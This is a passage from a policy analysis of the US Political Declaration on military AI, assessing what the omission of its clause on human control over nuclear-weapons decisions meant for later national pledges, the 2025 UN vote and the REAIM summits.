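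In May 2024 Paul Dean, of the State Department's arms control bureau, told reporters that the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI". He said it had made this commitment publicly with Britain and France and "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". He called this "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior", according to Nordot, which relayed a Fox News report. He also promoted the Declaration in the same briefing, and a Chinese diplomat could fairly have asked why it left out such an important norm.

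The inconsistency was minor. Dean was asking China and Russia to say only what the United States and two other nuclear powers had already said about their own forces. But he lacked wider support. If the Declaration had kept the clause and dozens of governments had still endorsed it, he could have told Beijing and Moscow that those governments expected this of them. Jenkins had hoped to build this kind of pressure in 2023.

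The pressure would probably not have achieved much. Neither China nor Russia had endorsed the Declaration in any form. Depp wanted the United States to pursue the pledge with both countries, but expected resistance from Russia in particular because it "champions nuclear systems that blur the line of human control".

China's behaviour also suggests that the omission did little harm. In November 2024, six months after Dean's appeal, President Xi joined President Biden in affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, traces the statement to talks on AI that the two governments held that May. There is no sign that the omission came up in those talks or slowed them.

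The clause as drafted in February 2023 was unlikely to attract China, and might even have made the Declaration less acceptable to China had it been kept. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, China refused to support the Seoul Blueprint mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, which repeated the clause's wording. The sentence Xi accepted two months after the Seoul summit covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may have disliked the broader wording, or it may have preferred to make such a promise directly to the United States rather than at a summit organised by American allies.

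### What nuclear-armed states have promised since 2023

By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some public statement in favour of human control. The Arms Control Association collects these statements in a fact sheet, which lists none from Israel or North Korea. Britain's main commitments date from 2022. The others have all said something since the United States dropped the clause:

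| When | Who | What they said | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | China and the United States | They "affirmed the need to maintain human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | AI should not compromise "positive human actions" and other safeguards | Weapons, the checking of orders and their execution |
| In reply to a 2024 UN resolution | Pakistan | It supports "meaningful human control" and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle | Decisions on nuclear employment |
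| November 2025 | China | "All relevant weapons systems" should be under human control | Not explicitly nuclear weapons |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions "will remain under human control" | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| 2026 NPT conference | Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
| 2026 NPT conference | France | It recalled its 2022 commitment | Informing and executing |
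| 2026 NPT conference | United States | It will keep a human "in the loop" | Informing and executing |

This record is the best argument that the omission did not matter much. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025 counted four of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states as having made a political statement on human control. Russia, the fifth, appears to have made one in its report to the 2026 conference. India and Pakistan made their statements without having endorsed the Declaration. The principle thus spread among the governments that most needed to accept it, even though the Declaration did not contain it.

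But the statements do not amount to a shared rule. Of those made since 2023, only the French and American ones clearly cover the informing stage. Russia's is broad but vague, since a person could play a "decisive role" by approving whatever a computer recommends. Saalman finds that China has not made clear what it means by "human control". She also notes that in its 2025 white paper China returned to the general phrase about "relevant weapon systems" that it had used at the United Nations in 2021.

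American policy is also ambiguous. Saalman points out that the United States refers to human *control* over nuclear decisions but only to human *judgment* over the use of conventional weapons. An aircraft that can carry either kind of bomb might come under both standards, and it is unclear when the stricter one would start to apply.

The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into effect. *AI and Nuclear Command*, a feature article it published in November 2026, calls for security agreements that turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". The 2026 NPT conference produced no such agreement and ended without consensus on any outcome document, so what Russia, France and the United States had put in their reports remained separate national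 statements.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judges the promises more severely. It argues that governments have found it "relatively easy" to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself but "have not yet made formal commitments" to renounce one. The assessment is notable because Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office probably drafted the Declaration, now directs Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The criticism is fair if "formal" means legally binding between states. Keeping the clause would not have created such a commitment, because the Declaration was not legally binding.

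Some newer proposals do not start from the Declaration. In September 2026 Brookings, a Washington think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which one author gives an American perspective and the other a Chinese one. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes their plan as building on the Biden-Xi principle. The plan concerns crises in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a cyber operation, leaving leaders only minutes to decide how to respond. The principle is a better starting point than the Declaration for experts trying to involve both Washington and Beijing, because both presidents accepted it and China never endorsed the Declaration.

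### The United Nations vote

A harder test of the promises came in the autumn of 2025, when Mexico introduced a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution demanded that "human control and oversight" continue until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. The United Nations recorded the committee vote as 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had jointly promised human control in 2022, voted against, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea.

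*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, India and Pakistan were not among the nine opponents, so they must have abstained. Pakistan had told the United Nations that it supported the principle and wanted all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

These votes do not prove that the earlier promises were insincere. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), begins by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the "only absolute guarantee" against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could accept human control and still reject that sentence. The United States also objected more broadly to UN action on AI. It said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over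 AI" when explaining its vote against a separate resolution on military AI.

The 2025 vote probably hurt the credibility of the American promise more than the 2023 omission had. In 2023 the United States left human control out of a text to which other governments might have objected, and a sceptic could say it gave way on a detail to win partners. Its vote against a text that demanded human control and that 118 governments supported is harder to excuse, because the US delegation could have abstained, as China did, or stated that it supported the principle but not the language on disarmament.

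The vote also helps explain the drafters' problem in 2023. Depp thought that states without nuclear weapons had resisted the clause because it seemed to accept those weapons. The UN resolution instead tied human control to disarmament, and won broad support but none from nuclear-armed states. Both groups could endorse only a sentence that implied neither that nuclear weapons are legitimate nor that their owners must soon give them up. The Seoul Blueprint came close, with a mild reference to a world free of nuclear weapons, and four nuclear-armed states supported it.

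### What endorsing states did with the Declaration

The Declaration's credibility also depended on whether governments acted on its remaining provisions. The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 in College Park, Maryland. GovConExec reports that 46 of the 53 endorsing states attended, along with observers from 14 countries that had not endorsed the text. According to the University of Maryland, a 54th state joined during the meeting.

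Breaking Defense (2024) describes an agenda that drew heavily on Pentagon practice, including the department's ethical principles and Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands explained how they were developing national policies to carry out the measures. The states planned three working groups, including one on assurance that would explore guidelines on testing and safeguards.

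An earlier Breaking Defense article reports that US officials wanted an indefinite series of annual conferences, each hosted by a different endorsing state. Between conferences, smaller groups would hold workshops and wargames, then report back so the full meeting could record what they had learned. One official thought that preparing for the first conference had already been useful because it forced each government to work out which of its agencies was responsible for military AI. This benefit was modest, but greater for countries that had never had a policy on the subject.

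The second plenary was due in 2025, but the process stopped when the US administration changed. Just Security mentions only a plenary and working groups as results of the process, and no finished guidelines. National policies are weak evidence of the Declaration's influence, because many of the endorsing states had already accepted similar principles. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands did more than endorse the text, as they were willing to describe their work to other governments.

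Given this short history, the omission can have done only limited harm. With the clause in the text, the working groups might have discussed human control over nuclear decisions for about a year. They would have had trouble making progress because the three nuclear powers among them keep most details of their command systems secret. The groups might still have agreed on simple definitions, such as which steps count as "informing" a decision, which would have helped the governments that later issued their own statements.

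### The Declaration under the Trump administration

In October 2025 RSIS found that the US administration had not rescinded the Declaration, but that its principles seemed to receive little attention in American discussion of military AI. The Declaration has no secretariat or expiry date, so this situation can continue indefinitely. Endorsing states can still apply the measures, and any of them could call a meeting, but the United States had been the organiser and no other state appears to have taken over that role.

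Other decisions show how far US policy has moved. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and restricts the use of AI only to "any lawful use". *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project for a UN institute, describes a shift from multilateral leadership under Biden to a more isolationist approach. It cites the criticism in the administration's AI Action Plan that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulation.

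Supporters of the Declaration noticed the change. Horowitz had promoted the Declaration as a Pentagon official, but in February 2026 he and Kahn suggested in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the REAIM summits could take over some of the work on building states' capacities "previously done" under the Declaration.

They were writing just after the third REAIM summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its outcome document, "Pathways to Action", and neither the United States nor China did. RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* lists Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. The total later reached 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), but that was still well below the number that had supported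 the Seoul Blueprint.

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, lists some of the document's 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, rigorous testing and training for the people who use the systems. Most of these closely resemble measures in the Declaration, so the US refusal to sign did more to undermine the Declaration than the absence of one clause. Other governments could reasonably conclude that Washington no longer cared much about the measures it had asked them to endorse.

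Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind their adversaries. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. None of these explanations involves nuclear weapons.

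The A Coruña document also left out human control over nuclear decisions, although the Seoul Blueprint had included it 17 months earlier. A commission that the Dutch government set up to advise the REAIM process had recommended a legally binding agreement on such control. RSIS was not surprised by the omission, because it thinks nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That explanation is incomplete, since Britain and France signed in A Coruña and had also supported the nuclear sentence in Seoul. The sentence may have lacked a sponsor once the United States stopped leading the discussions.

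The A Coruña document, which omitted the nuclear sentence, won about 20 fewer supporters than the Blueprint, which contained it. This is further evidence that leaving out nuclear weapons does not by itself attract support. The political circumstances differed too much for the comparison to show how many governments the sentence would have deterred, but relations with Washington clearly mattered more than the sentence did.

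### Who gets the credit for the nuclear pledge

The Washington Examiner featured the nuclear clause prominently in its February coverage of the Declaration, and the November text has the same title as the February one. A reader who found only the February articles would naturally believe that the endorsing states had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

Later specialist writing is usually more careful. SIPRI (2025) comes closest to wrongly crediting the 2023 Declaration with the pledge when it lists the Declaration between the three-power working paper and the Seoul Blueprint, in a passage on how governments have tried to govern AI in nuclear weapons. A reader of that list alone could assume that all three documents contain the pledge. But SIPRI also cites the clause as part of the February text and reports Jenkins's explanation for its removal, so its overall account is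 accurate. Saalman and RSIS discuss the Declaration without attributing the pledge to it.

Mistakes about related documents are easier to find. Grantland and colleagues write that Biden and Xi agreed on "prohibiting AI control of autonomous weapons", but their statement was about nuclear weapons. An RSIS commentary repeatedly calls the Biden-Xi statement a "political declaration", even though it also discusses the actual Political Declaration. Saalman writes that China did not endorse the 2023 REAIM call to action, but it did. The Reuters report on A Coruña merges the documents from The Hague and Seoul into a single "blueprint for action" that China had refused to support.

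These slips show how easily even attentive readers confuse several non-binding texts with similar names, dates and supporters, but they are not evidence that the United States misled anyone. The confusion may have limited the damage to the Declaration's reputation, because some readers probably still credit it with a clause it no longer has. It also makes the pledge harder to use, because anyone who wants to remind a nuclear-armed government of its promise must first find the right document, which in most cases is the government's own statement.
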